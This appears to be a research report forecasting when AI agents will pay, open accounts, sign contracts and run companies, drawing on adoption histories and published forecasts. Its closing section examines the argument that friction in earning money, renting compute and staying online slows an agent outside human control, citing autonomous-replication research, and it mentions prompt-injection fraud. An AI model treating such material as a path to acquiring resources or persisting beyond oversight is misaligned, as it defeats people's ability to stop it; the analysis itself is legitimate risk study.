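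| Electronic mortgage notes, share of loans on the US industry's main register | 2000 | 2004 (4) | About 2019 (18) | 2025 (about 25) | Not after 26 years |
| Open banking users, share of UK adults | 2018 | 2018 (0) | About 2019 (1–2) | About 2022 (4) | Not after nearly 9 years |
| Open banking payments, share of all UK payments | 2018 | 2018 (0) | About 2026 (8) | Not yet | Not yet |
| Pix, share of Brazilian non-cash payments | 2020 | 2020 (0) | Within two months | 2021 (about 1) | About 2025 (4–5) |
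| 1990s micropayments, share of web purchases | About 1995 | About 1995 (0) | Apparently never | Never | Never |
| SET, share of online card payments | 1997 | About 1997 (0) | Unclear | Never | Never |

All of these systems, including the ones that failed, worked within four years of the enabling date, so reaching the *working* stage, as x402 has, is weak evidence that a practice will become common. The time from *working* to *common* ranged from about one year for Pix to 24 years for online shopping, and it was shortest where a regulator made banks take part.

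Seven rows are also too few to give a reliable average, and they are not a random sample. Statistical agencies start counting a practice once it seems important, so successful practices have long official data series, whereas nobody published a quarterly share for DigiCash, which failed. A forecaster who looks only for cases with good data will therefore find mostly successes.

Suppose 30 percent of new payment standards eventually become common, and half of those do so within 20 years. Someone who studied only the successes would give a new standard a 50 percent chance of becoming common within 20 years, but the true chance would be 15 percent.

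The choice of enabling date can also bias the result. Payment through code 402 is nearly 30 years old if counted from the web standard that reserved the code, but less than two if counted from the launch of x402 in May 2025. The earlier date makes x402 look like the latest attempt at an idea that has repeatedly failed, while the later one makes it look like a technology with most of its growth ahead. A forecaster should choose the rule for setting enabling dates before calculating any lags, and apply it to the failures too.

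## What published forecasts say and how such forecasts have fared

Consultancies, banks and payment companies have published estimates of how much software agents will buy, most of them for 2030. For the United States, these range from about a tenth of online shopping to about half, partly because the forecasters count different things as an agent's purchase.

### What the forecasters count

The consultancy McKinsey published one of the largest estimates in October 2025. In *The agentic commerce opportunity*, Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel (2025) calculated that agents could "orchestrate" $900 billion to $1 trillion of American consumer spending on goods by 2030. They did not define "orchestrate", but in their example of a family moving house, the agent picks out furniture and buys it only after the user approves, so an orchestrated purchase does not have to be a native one. They explained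 their method only in a one-sentence footnote, which mentions Census data and forecast adoption rates but does not give the rates.

Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) counts purchases that an AI agent "initiated, influenced, or completed", but not those in which AI only helped with search or discovery. Bain expects such purchases to make up 15 to 25 percent of US e-commerce. But it ends the report by predicting that AI will be "completing up to a quarter of transactions". This is a much stronger claim, because an agent can influence a sale without completing it.

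Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* (2025) gives a lower forecast of 10 percent of US online retail in its likely case and 20 percent in its optimistic case. The bank did not specify whether this includes purchases that the user approves. It also estimated from a survey that 23 percent of Americans had bought something through AI in the previous month. Most of those buyers had probably taken an AI's advice and then paid in the ordinary way, since agents placed only about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday a year later.

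Juniper Research, a firm that sells market forecasts, uses stricter wording. It counts purchases that agents both decide on and carry out autonomously, according to Pipeline's *Agentic Commerce Transactions to Hit 120 Billion by 2031*. Hello Partner's *Agentic Commerce Users Could Reach 1.3 Billion Globally by 2031* reports that Juniper expects the value of these purchases to rise from $8 billion worldwide in 2026 to $3.5 trillion in 2031, more than tripling each year on average.

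Juniper's numbers for 2026 are hard to reconcile with its definition. It puts the number of users at just under 300 million, yet according to FutureCFO's *Study* (2026) it expected only pilot deployments this year. It also expects about 620 million transactions, or roughly two per user. Alipay alone had reported 120 million transactions by February, and a person was probably present for most of them. Juniper may therefore be counting purchases that people confirm.

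In its best-known forecast, Mastercard (2026) predicted in September 2026 that by 2030 more than one in ten online shoppers, or over 300 million people, would routinely use agents to buy things. The forecast counts people, so someone who let an agent reorder coffee every month and bought everything else in person might qualify. Mastercard attributes the prediction to four futurists, and wrote "will" in the headline but "could" in the notes to editors.

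The same report put consumer spending through agents at £370 billion (roughly $500 billion) a year, according to The Paypers. Nine months earlier, Mastercard had projected a $1.7 trillion market for 2030, as Retail Insider's *AI becoming increasingly more critical for retailers* (2025) reported. The earlier figure also covered agents acting for businesses, so the lower figure may not be a downward revision.

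The research firm EMARKETER (2026) includes in its measure of AI shopping any order placed on a general AI platform or through a link from one, and any order from a session in which the shopper used a retailer's own assistant. If a customer asks Amazon's assistant about battery sizes and then buys batteries, the order would count. Canaves, in *US Ecommerce 2026*, expects AI's share of US online retail to grow from 3.2 percent in 2026 to 15.8 percent in 2030, apparently on this measure. The 2026 share is about 200 times the agents' share of Black Friday orders.

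A forecast from the research company Gartner leaves out such referrals. Shen (2026), in *Balance AI Checkouts With Digital Commerce Channels*, predicted that AI platforms' own checkouts and AI agents would handle 20 percent of digital commerce transactions by 2030. The 20 percent still includes purchases that a person confirms inside a chatbot. One of Shen's examples was Instant Checkout, which OpenAI gave up about two months later.

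The marketing research company WARC and the advertising agency PHD use the widest measure. They count any consumer spending that agents "facilitate", from discovery to repeat orders (Tarre, 2026, *Agentic AI-facilitated spending to hit USD $3.35tn by 2030*).

| Forecast | Published | What it counts | Region and total | Figure for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **McKinsey** (Schumacher and colleagues) | October 2025 | Purchases of goods that agents "orchestrate" | US consumer retail | $900 billion–$1 trillion |
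| **Morgan Stanley** | December 2025 | Spending by "agentic shoppers" | US online retail | $190–385 billion (10–20%) |
| **Bain** | December 2025 | Purchases that agents initiate, influence or complete | US e-commerce | $300–500 billion (15–25%) |
| **Gartner** (Shen) | January 2026 | Checkout on an AI platform or by an agent | Digital commerce transactions | 20% |
| **Juniper** (FutureCFO) | April 2026 | Purchases that agents decide on and make | World | $1.5 trillion |
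| **EMARKETER** (Canaves) | 2026 | Orders linked to an AI platform or assistant | US online retail | 15.8% |
| **WARC and PHD** (Tarre) | July 2026 | Spending that agents facilitate | All consumer spending worldwide | $3.35 trillion (3.8%) |
| **Mastercard** | September 2026 | People who routinely buy through agents | Online shoppers worldwide | More than 10% |

### How much of the spread is definition

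For 2026, WARC and PHD estimate "facilitated" spending at $944 billion, while Juniper estimates spending that agents complete themselves at $8 billion. The first figure is 118 times the second, and different expectations about the future cannot explain the gap because both figures are for the current year. By 2030 the ratio falls to a little over two. If both forecasts were right and covered the same kinds of buyer, the share of "facilitated" spending that agents complete themselves would have to rise from under 1 percent in 2026 to about 45 percent in 2030.

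The consultancy BCG has estimated both a loose and a strict measure for the same market, so the gap between them comes from the definitions rather than from disagreement between forecasters. In a talk published as Stripe's *The agentic shift*, a BCG speaker estimated that agents could assist with 55 percent of US e-commerce. commercetools' *AI and agentic commerce statistics 2026* (2026) adds that fully autonomous agents would drive 18 percent, about a third as much.

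Applying that ratio to the gap between McKinsey and Morgan Stanley gives:

- McKinsey's midpoint against Morgan Stanley's likely case: $950 billion ÷ $190 billion = 5
- McKinsey's midpoint on the strict measure: $950 billion × 18 ÷ 55 ≈ $311 billion
- What remains: $311 billion ÷ $190 billion ≈ 1.6

Differences in definition would then account for a factor of about three, and real disagreement for a factor of 1.6, which is less than the range Morgan Stanley gives for its own forecast. The calculation assumes that McKinsey's "orchestrated" matches BCG's "assisted" and that Morgan Stanley meant autonomous purchases. Neither firm's wording is clear enough to confirm these assumptions.

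The same method makes other forecasts look further apart. EMARKETER's 15.8 percent includes purchases that AI only helped with. If agents completed a third of the purchases it counts, their share would be about 5 percent, a quarter of the 20 percent that Gartner expects.

The forecasts also use different totals for US e-commerce. *Agentic Commerce*, a BCG white paper (Batra, Panjwani and colleagues, 2025), puts the 2024 total at $2.3 trillion, about twice the Census Bureau's figure for online retail. BCG's 18 percent is therefore worth almost $400 billion, more than the top of Morgan Stanley's range, although Morgan Stanley's optimistic percentage is higher.

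"Influence" is an especially broad term. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, attributed about 20 percent of worldwide online holiday sales in 2025 to the influence of AI and agents, according to the State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* But less than 1 percent of visits to retail and travel sites that season came from AI tools, according to the payments consultancy Flagship Advisory Partners. Most of the influence must have come from retailers' own AI features, or from shoppers who consulted a chatbot and then visited the shop separately.

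None of these forecasts measures native use, because none requires the person to be absent when the agent pays. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a likely 10 percent could prove correct even if payments by delegated agents did not become *common*.

### What the forecasters sell

McKinsey, Bain and BCG advise retailers on how to respond to the change they predict. Mastercard sells payment services for agents, and WARC and PHD help brands advertise to shoppers who use agents. Juniper Research sells its full set of forecasts, *Agentic Commerce Market*, at a list price of $5,822.50. It also ranks payment companies, and Mastercard advertises its first place in that ranking.

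A forecaster's interest in the result affects which forecasts get published, though it doesn't make a forecast wrong. A consultancy that expected little change would have less to sell and less reason to issue a press release. Vendors then repeat the numbers without the definitions. commercetools, which sells e-commerce software, lists forecasts from Bain, Gartner, Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan (up to 25 percent of US online sales) one after another, which makes four different measures look like agreement among four experts.

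The largest forecast for consumer spending comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which projects that agents could facilitate $8 trillion of online spending in 2030, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Agents Are Coming for Online Shopping*. All retail e-commerce worldwide is on course for $6.88 trillion in 2026, according to SAP's *The state of e-commerce* (2026), so ARK must be counting far more than online shopping.

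### Sceptics and downward revisions

Forrester wrote in mid-2026 that very few consumers let agents buy without direct oversight, and that most "agentic" shopping was still conversation. Its survey of online adults in the US, Britain and Canada found that three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent paying on its own, even within limits they had set in advance (Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents*). BCG found that 42 percent of American consumers would let an agent buy for them in at least one product category. Both can be true because a person can be uncomfortable with agents paying in general and still let one reorder dishwasher tablets.

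Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) criticises projections with wide ranges and argues that the slow, steady growth of online shopping is the right comparison. Activant invests in technology companies, so its caution goes against its commercial interest.

EMARKETER has cut its December 2025 forecast for 2026 sales through AI platforms such as ChatGPT by about 4 percent, to $19.74 billion, according to its *Retailers hold AI commerce advantage over ChatGPT*. It also cut its growth forecasts for later years, citing people's "tepid interest in outsourcing their purchases to an agent". Before these cuts, Lamb's *AI Commerce 2026* forecast that these sales would reach $144 billion, or 8.8 percent of online retail, by 2029.

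Gartner (2025) predicted that 20 percent of monetary transactions would be programmable by 2030, to give agents "economic agency", but warned that incompatible standards would "prevent AI agents and machine customers from acting as true economic actors". Programmable payments also need not involve agents. For example, a landlord could use one to release a deposit automatically.

### Expert panels and prediction markets

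Forecasters who don't sell to retailers have mostly asked about other topics. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The published highlights of its mid-2026 surveys include no question about agents' purchases, bank accounts or companies. The closest question is in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), where the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Separate forecasts for each pace of AI progress would suit agent commerce too, but none of the market forecasts in the table includes them.

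On Metaculus, a forecasting website, 79 people gave an 8 percent chance that before 2030 an AI would turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months on a retail web platform (Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”*). Hardly any human shopkeeper achieves a tenfold return, so the low probability is compatible with agents doing a great deal of ordinary trade.

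Forecasting questions about legal standing mostly concern whether an AI will have rights of its own. In Manifold's *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?*, a play-money market, traders put the probability at 38 percent in December 2025. To resolve yes, the question requires federal law to let an AI do at least two of three things in its own name: own assets, keep financial accounts and carry out transactions. A year earlier, Manifold's *Will some AIs have a right to own property* stood at 29 percent for 2050. That probability should be the higher of the two, because the question allowed ten more years and also accepted state law. Very few people traded in either market, so the odds reflect little more than a handful of opinions.

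Metaculus' *When will U.S. law recognize an artificial entity as a natural person?* (2023) concerns a much stronger form of legal recognition than a legal wrapper needs. It also excludes companies that use AI, so it would not cover a wrapper. Its median answer in March 2025 was 2050, with half of the probability between 2041 and 2067. No panel or market seems to have asked when an agent will control a company with no human member, or when a bank will open an account for one. There also seems to be no published forecast of whether Delaware will pass its AIC bill, although that question would be easy to settle.

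### How earlier forecasts fared

In 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicted that within a year a major retailer would report more than 5 percent of its online sales from agentic checkout and that spending on advertising to agents would reach $5 billion. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades both predictions as misses. In January, Prosus (2026), a technology investor, had predicted that a major retailer would report a 10 percent share.

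The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 (48 percent) as correct. It chooses bold predictions and attaches no probabilities, so we can't tell from this rate whether the forecasters were overconfident. It now predicts that by late 2027 Visa or Mastercard will adopt a dispute rule assigning liability for agents' purchases. Such a rule would fill the largest gap in the card schemes, and anyone will be able to check whether it has been adopted.

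Differing definitions also make older forecasts of online shopping hard to judge. In September 1999, Forrester predicted that US online retail, including leisure travel, would reach $184 billion in 2004. An annual survey that Forrester ran for the trade association Shop.org also included travel and put 2004 sales at about $141 billion, so the forecast was 1.3 times the survey's estimate. It was 2.7 times the Census Bureau's first estimate of $69.2 billion, which excluded travel. Sales passed $184 billion in 2006 with travel included and in 2011 under the Bureau's definition.

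The record for open banking is worse. In 2018 the accounting firm PwC and the Open Data Institute forecast that 64 percent of British adults would use it by 2022. At the end of that year it had about seven million users, or at most 13 percent of adults, since some people may have been counted twice. The forecast was about five times too high, and the number of users had still not reached that level by the end of 2025.

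Voice shopping is a closer parallel because it also involved asking a machine to buy things. In 2018, OC&C Strategy Consultants predicted that Americans would spend $40 billion a year through smart speakers by 2022, up from $2 billion. There are no official statistics to check this against, but people used their speakers mainly for music, timers and questions, and voice never became an important way to shop.

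Forecasts about business purchasing are even harder to score. Gartner expects agents to be involved in 90 percent of these purchases by 2028, a share worth more than $15 trillion. In January 2000 Gartner forecast that online trade between businesses would reach $7.29 trillion worldwide by 2004, then cut this to about $6 trillion a little over a year later, after the dot-com crash. No agreed worldwide count of this trade existed to test either forecast.

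Forrester's and PwC's forecasts were too high by factors of 1.3 to 5. If Morgan Stanley's likely figure of 10 percent is too high by the same factors, agents would account for between 2 and 8 percent of US online retail in 2030. This correction is crude because it rests on two forecasts, and people are more likely to remember forecasts that failed spectacularly. Forecasts of new technology can also be far too low. McKinsey reportedly told AT&T in the early 1980s that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000, but it had more than 100 million.

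Forecasters have lately underestimated what AI can do. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and AI experts 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. A forecast of agent purchases depends on both AI's abilities, which forecasters have tended to underestimate, and people's willingness to change how they pay, which they have tended to overestimate.

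## Estimating dates for each layer from past adoption

The published forecasts don't measure native use, so an estimate of when it will spread needs another starting point. Reference-class forecasting starts with how similar past cases turned out, then adjusts for what is different about the new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this approach in the 1970s because people who think only about the details of their own plan tend to be too optimistic about it.

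The seven practices described above are a small reference class. Two of them (Pix and open banking in Britain, measured by number of users) became *common* within about four years of the enabling date, while online shopping and electronic mortgage notes took about 25 years. The other three have not become common. If these proportions held, a practice that became possible in 2025 or 2026 would have a 29 percent chance of being common by 2030 and a 57 percent chance by about 2050. The true chances are probably lower, because successes are better documented than failures and because regulators required banks to take part in both of the fast cases.

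### The logistic curve

Counting cases ignores how far a practice has already spread. The usual formula for a diffusion curve, the logistic function, takes this into account:

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here *s(t)* is the practice's share of the relevant activity at time *t*, and *L* is the ceiling the share approaches. *t₀* is the time when the share reaches half of *L*, and *e* is about 2.718. The growth rate, *k*, sets how steep the curve is. While the share is small, it multiplies by about e^k each year, so it grows by 35 percent a year if *k* is 0.3 and nearly triples if *k* is 1.

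To find how long a practice takes to go from share *a* to share *b*, rearrange the formula:

s / (L − s) = e^(k(t − t₀))

The left side divides the share already reached by the share still to come. As *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) points out, this ratio grows exponentially along the whole curve, even after the share itself has begun to level off. Taking natural logarithms at the two dates and subtracting one from the other removes *t₀*. Dividing by *k* then gives the time:

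T = (1/k) × ln[(b / (L − b)) / (a / (L − a))]

Suppose a practice has 0.1 percent of the activity and could eventually take all of it, so *L* is 1. The ratio is 0.001 today and will be 0.111 when the share reaches 10 percent, which is 111 times as much. The natural logarithm of 111 is 4.71, so the practice becomes common in about 16 years if *k* is 0.3 and in under five if *k* is 1. Going from 10 to 50 percent takes about seven more years if *k* is 0.3 and two if *k* is 1. Becoming common therefore takes about two-thirds of the total time the practice needs to become the default.

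### Growth rates from the histories

Two points on a curve are enough to calculate *k* if *L* is known. The table assumes that *L* is 1.

| Practice | Change in share | *k* per year | Years from 0.1 to 10 percent at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, US | 1 to 10 percent, 2000–2019 | 0.13 | 36 |
| Electronic mortgage notes, US | 1 to 10 percent, 2019–2025 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Open banking payments, UK | 0.3 to 1 percent, 2023–2026 | 0.43 | 11 |
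| Open banking users, UK | 2 to 9 percent, 2020–2022 | 0.84 | 6 |
| Pix, first year | 1 to 10 percent, 2021 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Pix, later years | 10 to 50 percent, 2021–2025 | 0.6 | 8 |

The rate *k* can change over time. For Pix, it fell by about four-fifths after the first year. The rates also leave out some practices' slow start. Electronic mortgage notes look fairly quick here only because the calculation begins in 2019, after the 14 years in which almost no lender used the register.

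### How poorly early data fix the curve

Forecasts of online shopping in its first years would have varied widely depending on when they were made. The shares below come from the U.S. Census Bureau, and the last column again assumes that *L* is 1.

| Data available | *k* | Predicted date for 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 percent in late 1999, 1.0 percent in the third quarter of 2000 | 0.69 | Early 2004 |
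| 1.0 percent in the third quarter of 2000, 1.1 percent a year later | 0.10 | Mid-2025 |
| 0.6 percent in late 1999, 1.8 percent in the third quarter of 2003 | 0.30 | Late 2009 |

The share actually reached 10 percent in early 2019. In the second row, even rounding makes a large difference. A published rise from 1.0 to 1.1 percent could reflect no true rise at all, or a true rise from 0.95 to 1.15 percent, which would give a date of 2013.

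The ceiling is harder still to estimate. While *s* is tiny compared with *L*, the curve is almost exactly exponential, so early data give almost no information about the ceiling. For example, if two practices both start at 0.01 percent of an activity with a *k* of 0.84, but one has a ceiling of 100 percent and the other a ceiling of 5 percent, both will have about 0.12 percent after three years. After ten years, the first will have 31 percent and the second 4.5 percent.

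*Beyond S-curves* (2022) concludes that a curve fitted only to the beginning of a technology's growth is too uncertain to be very useful. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) says that determining the timescale takes data from beyond the midpoint of the curve, when few people still need the forecast. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes 35,000 fits to simulated data and warns that fitted curves tend to flatten too early and too low, so it advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. That is reasonable for a technology already known to be spreading. But "early failure & early success look identical early", as the programmer Kent Beck put it (in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*), and the same advice would have been bad for forecasting DigiCash, which failed.

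The ceiling for online shopping is still uncertain after 26 years of data. The online share rose from 16.3 to 17.1 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's figures before the November revision. If the ceiling is 100 percent, *k* has fallen from 0.13 to 0.06. If the ceiling is 25 percent, *k* has stayed at about 0.15, which fits better. Both ceilings imply a share of 20 or 21 percent in 2030, but by 2050 the share would be 45 percent with the higher ceiling and 25 percent with the lower one.

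One way around this is to assume a ceiling. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023), for example, sets it at the total number of cars. For agents, the equivalent is to set *L* to 1 when calculating dates and separately estimate the chance that the practice stalls before reaching the threshold.

### Does AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to have large economic effects. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, separates four steps: inventing a method, building products with it, individual decisions to adopt those products, and the wider diffusion that requires firms and laws to change. They argue that each step has its own speed limit and that a better model mainly speeds up the early ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal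 technology*, they give the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century although the drawbacks of not replacing it are plain.

Surveys of generative AI seem to contradict them. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* found that 60.8 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in August 2026, and that it took a third as long as the personal computer to reach a similar level of use at work. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) estimates that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption that AI reached in two.

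Narayanan and Kapoor reply that citing such numbers confuses access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan made a similar point in slides for a World Bank conference: 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The Harvard tracker now puts the share of work hours at 5.3 percent, which is higher but still far below what the share of adults using it suggests. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption at work "widespread but shallow" because fewer than half of the workers in most occupations use it.

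The disagreement is largely about what to measure, and the choice has a big effect on *k*:

- The share of American adults who have ever used generative AI rose from 45 to 75 percent in two years, according to Wham (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, written for a technology trade association. That gives a *k* of 0.65.
- The Pew Research Center found that chatbot use rose from 33 to 49 percent of adults in two years (TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society*), for a *k* of 0.33.
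- The share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August, as Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, reports for Epoch AI. That gives a *k* of about 2.4.

At those rates, going from 0.1 to 10 percent would take seven years, 14 years or two years. Even the lowest rate is more than twice that of online shopping, so the surveys support using faster rates for agents than e-commerce history alone would suggest. But unlike asking a chatbot for a recipe, buying through an agent requires a seller to accept the order and someone to bear the loss if the order is wrong.

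The thinking models example also partly weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They report that use of these models rose sharply once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A company with hundreds of millions of users can sometimes remove a barrier by changing a default setting, and an assistant that offers to reorder washing powder could similarly remove a barrier to agent purchases.

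A second argument for fast adoption is that agents can use existing systems. The Anthropic report partly credits this for AI's fast uptake. But the payment companies do not describe those systems as ready. PYMNTS's *Why Building AI Agents Is No Longer the Hardest Part* (2026) reports that Mastercard's Sabrina Tharani thinks AI's ability to shop is advancing faster than commerce's ability to let it buy. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, saw people adopting AI for shopping but not yet for payment. In PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026), an executive at the payments company Adyen said the industry was barely past zero. All three companies sell products meant to fill these gaps, but they also have reasons to make the market sound further along than it is.

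The most radical argument is that agents will do the adapting themselves. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) sees no reason to think that AI can't learn any given human task, including managing other AIs. If so, an agent could connect a shop to x402, rewrite its catalogue for other agents and test the result overnight. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) respond in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI's performance on open-ended tasks increasingly lags its performance on tasks with a clear test of success. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote for them. That result has little bearing on connecting a shop to a payment protocol, which has a clear test of success.

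Programming was rarely the slow part of past adoption. Electronic mortgage notes had to wait for investors, and Britain's variable recurring payments had to wait for an agreement on price. Agents that write integrations for free would shorten a step that was already short. They could lead more sellers to experiment by lowering the cost, but a seller's lawyers would still want to know who pays for a mistake.

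Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework "unless and until" that happens. A sensible estimate therefore assumes that the use of delegated agents will grow much faster than online shopping did, and leaves some chance that the change will be far faster still. It does not assume that better models will change the law for independent agents.

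### Dates for each layer

The dates below are this reference's own estimates for the United States only, since adoption differs greatly between countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts AI use at more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and at under 10 percent in many poorer countries. The estimates also assume that American payment systems and company law survive in recognisable form until 2050.

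For the later stages of delegated use, the calculation uses three values of *k*, 0.43 (slow), 0.84 (middle) and 2 (fast). The slow value is the rate for open banking payments in Britain, and the middle value is the rate for open banking users there. The fast value is a little below the growth rate of near-daily AI use and well below Pix's growth rate in its first year.

| | *k* = 2 | *k* = 0.84 | *k* = 0.43 |
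|---|---|---|---|
| **Payments**: half of agents' Black Friday orders were native, or one order in 12,300 | 2030 | 2035 | 2043 |
| **Interfaces**: agents open one new business account in 10,000 at the start of 2028 | 2031 | 2036 | 2044 |
| **Contracts**: agents conclude one in 1,000 at the start of 2027, in whichever category they enter first | 2029 | 2032 | 2038 |

Each date is when the practice would become common. The starting share for payments is based on some evidence, while the other two are guesses. The formula uses the logarithm of the starting share, which limits the effect of errors in it. If the true share for payments were ten times smaller, the middle date would move from 2035 to 2038.

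Each range in the next table covers the middle 80 percent of plausible dates, assuming the practice reaches the stage by 2050. The percentage in brackets is the chance that it does. These chances are judgements that start from the reference class, then are raised because AI uptake is fast and lowered because the reference class is biased towards successes.

| | Permitted | Working | Common | Default |
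|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payments, delegated** | Reached | Reached in 2025 through x402 | 2030–2043 (60%) | 2032–2049 (30%) |
| **Payments, independent** | Reached, through x402 only | Reached in 2025 at x402 sellers | Under 5% | Under 2% |
| **Interfaces, delegated** | Reached at some providers | Reached at x402 sellers; ordinary accounts 2027–2029 (95%) | 2031–2044 (65%) | 2033–2049 (35%) |
| **Interfaces, independent** | Reached where no account is necessary; ordinary accounts 2029–2048 (20%) | Reached for data sold through x402; rented servers 2027–2030 (90%) | Under 5% | Under 2% |
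| **Contracts, delegated** | Reached in 2000 | Reached in 2025 through x402 purchases | 2029–2038 (80%) | 2030–2043 (55%) |
| **Legal wrappers, delegated** | 2027–2032 (80%) | 2028–2034 (75%) | 2037–2050 (10%) | Under 3% |
| **Legal wrappers, independent** | 2029–2048 (25%) | 2030–2049 (20%) | Under 2% | Under 1% |

The 60 percent for payments allows for a real possibility that people never want this, as Forrester's survey and the history of voice shopping suggest. The date also depends on what counts as a purchase. The x402 payments on Base that Ling and colleagues could not attribute to linked wallets ran at about 27 million a year. If the average online order is $100, Americans place some 12 billion orders a year, so those payments would equal 0.2 percent of the total by number. Counting them would bring the middle date forward by about four years, although many of the buyers may be outside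 the United States or may not be agents. Progress will also be hard to track in shops. PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* found that 90 percent of merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own sites or apps could consistently follow an AI-driven visit to a purchase.

Ordinary accounts need little more to move from *permitted* to *working*. Cloudflare would only have to let an agent accept its terms on the user's behalf, which E-SIGN already allows. It will take longer for agents to open a tenth of new business accounts, because providers such as banks and advertising platforms use sign-up checks to keep out fraudsters.

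Legal wrappers have the latest dates for delegated agents. *Permitted* means that a statute expressly lets an agent manage a company, as Delaware's draft would, and *common* means a tenth of new companies. The closest precedent is the LLC. Wyoming created the form in 1977, but few businesses used it until the IRS ruled in 1988 that an LLC could be taxed as a partnership, and most states passed their own statutes only in the 1990s. Delaware's trial would admit firms one at a time and could last until 2030, so a permanent form could hardly begin to spread before then. Most owners also have little reason to want one, since an ordinary LLC can already use an agent.

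Independent agents do not follow the pattern in the rest of the table. They have reached the *working* stage wherever a seller asks only for a stablecoin payment, and better software will probably extend this to rented servers within a few years. The logistic curve does not help with dates after that, because the remaining obstacles are identity rules that someone has to repeal or evade. The ranges for independent legal wrappers are wide because the outcome depends on one legislature or one judge. The chances for the last two stages are low partly because few people gain from an agent that is accountable to no one.

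### Events that would move the dates

A rule on who pays for agents' mistakes could have the largest effect on delegated payments, but whether it speeds up or slows adoption depends on who is liable. Fortune (2025), in an article about AI adoption in India, argues that organisations adopt AI when they can use it consistently "without shifting risk onto individuals". If the card networks put the loss on banks or agent developers, shoppers would have less to fear and shops would have less reason to demand a human at checkout. If that moved *k* from 0.43 to 0.84, delegated payments would become common in 2035 instead of 2043. A rule that held users responsible for anything within their budget would reassure merchants but might keep many shoppers away.

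A large fraud would probably delay adoption rather than stop it permanently. Panellists at a September 2026 roundtable that Mastercard convened with the trade outlet PYMNTS said that agent commerce needs the trust of both consumers and merchants to grow (PYMNTS, 2026). If a prompt-injection attack emptied thousands of accounts, halved the share of purchases made by agents and stopped growth for a year, regaining the lost half at a *k* of 0.84 would take another ten months, for a total delay of under two years. The damage would be greater if the fraud led to a law.

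| Event | Delegated agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Liability rule that protects users** | Payments and contracts earlier, by up to eight years; interfaces slightly earlier | Later, if the rule makes sellers identify a responsible party |
| **Liability rule that burdens users** | Payments and contracts later | Little change |
| **Delaware passes its bill in 2027** | Wrappers permitted in 2027 and working in 2028; payments and interfaces barely change | Wrappers slightly later, as other states copy a form that requires a responsible member |
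| **Congress blocks state AI companies** | Wrappers later, perhaps past 2035 | Wrappers later or never |
| **Large fraud through shopping agents** | Payments and interfaces one to three years later | Interfaces later, if hosts and stablecoin issuers add identity checks |
| **Amazon wins on its terms of service** | Interfaces and payments later at large shops; little change at x402 sellers | Little change |
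| **Ban on payments from unidentified wallets** | Little change, or slightly earlier if it makes sellers trust the remaining agents | Payments and interfaces fall back from *working* at law-abiding sellers |
| **Regulator makes banks and large shops admit authorised agents** | Payments and interfaces earlier, perhaps as fast as Pix | No change, because authorisation requires a principal |

Several of these events would move the dates for delegated and independent agents in opposite directions. The ban on unidentified wallets is the clearest case, but it would be the hardest to enforce, because a seller abroad could accept another token even if Circle blocked an address.

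## How risk arguments that count on friction change

Some accounts of AI risk assume that an agent outside human control would struggle to earn money, rent computers and stay online, and that this difficulty would give people time to stop it. Some of those obstacles will disappear as payment systems and online services open to agents. How much danger this adds depends on how much protection the obstacles provided.

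### The argument, premise by premise

1. An agent with no human support needs an income, an account to receive and spend it, computing power, and persistence, which means being able to carry on after someone shuts down one of its machines.
2. To get any of these, the agent currently has to pass for a person or find a person who will help.
3. Attempts to pass for a person often fail, and a helper costs money and may talk.
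4. A harmful agent would therefore spread slowly, and people would have time to notice it and respond.

The list of needs comes from early research on autonomous replication, which Kinniment and colleagues defined in 2023 as the ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and recognise when a plan has failed and try another. They did not require the agent to steal its own weights, because someone else might leak them. An agent with all these abilities could have thousands or millions of copies working for years, so it would be much harder to rule out particular kinds of damage.

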